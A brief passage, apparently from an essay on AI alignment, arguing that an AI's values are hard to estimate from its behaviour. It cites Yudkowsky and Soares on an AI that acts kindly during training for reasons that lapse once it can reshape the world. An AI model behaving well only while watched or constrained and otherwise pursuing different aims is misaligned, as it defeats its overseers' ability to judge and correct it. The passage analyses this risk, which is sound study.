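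These figures are personal guesses, and observing an AI's behaviour would not easily narrow their range. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI can act kindly in training for reasons that no longer apply once it can reshape the world. A concern with a billionth of the delegates would be especially hard to detect because it would affect the AI's choices only when almost nothing else was at stake.
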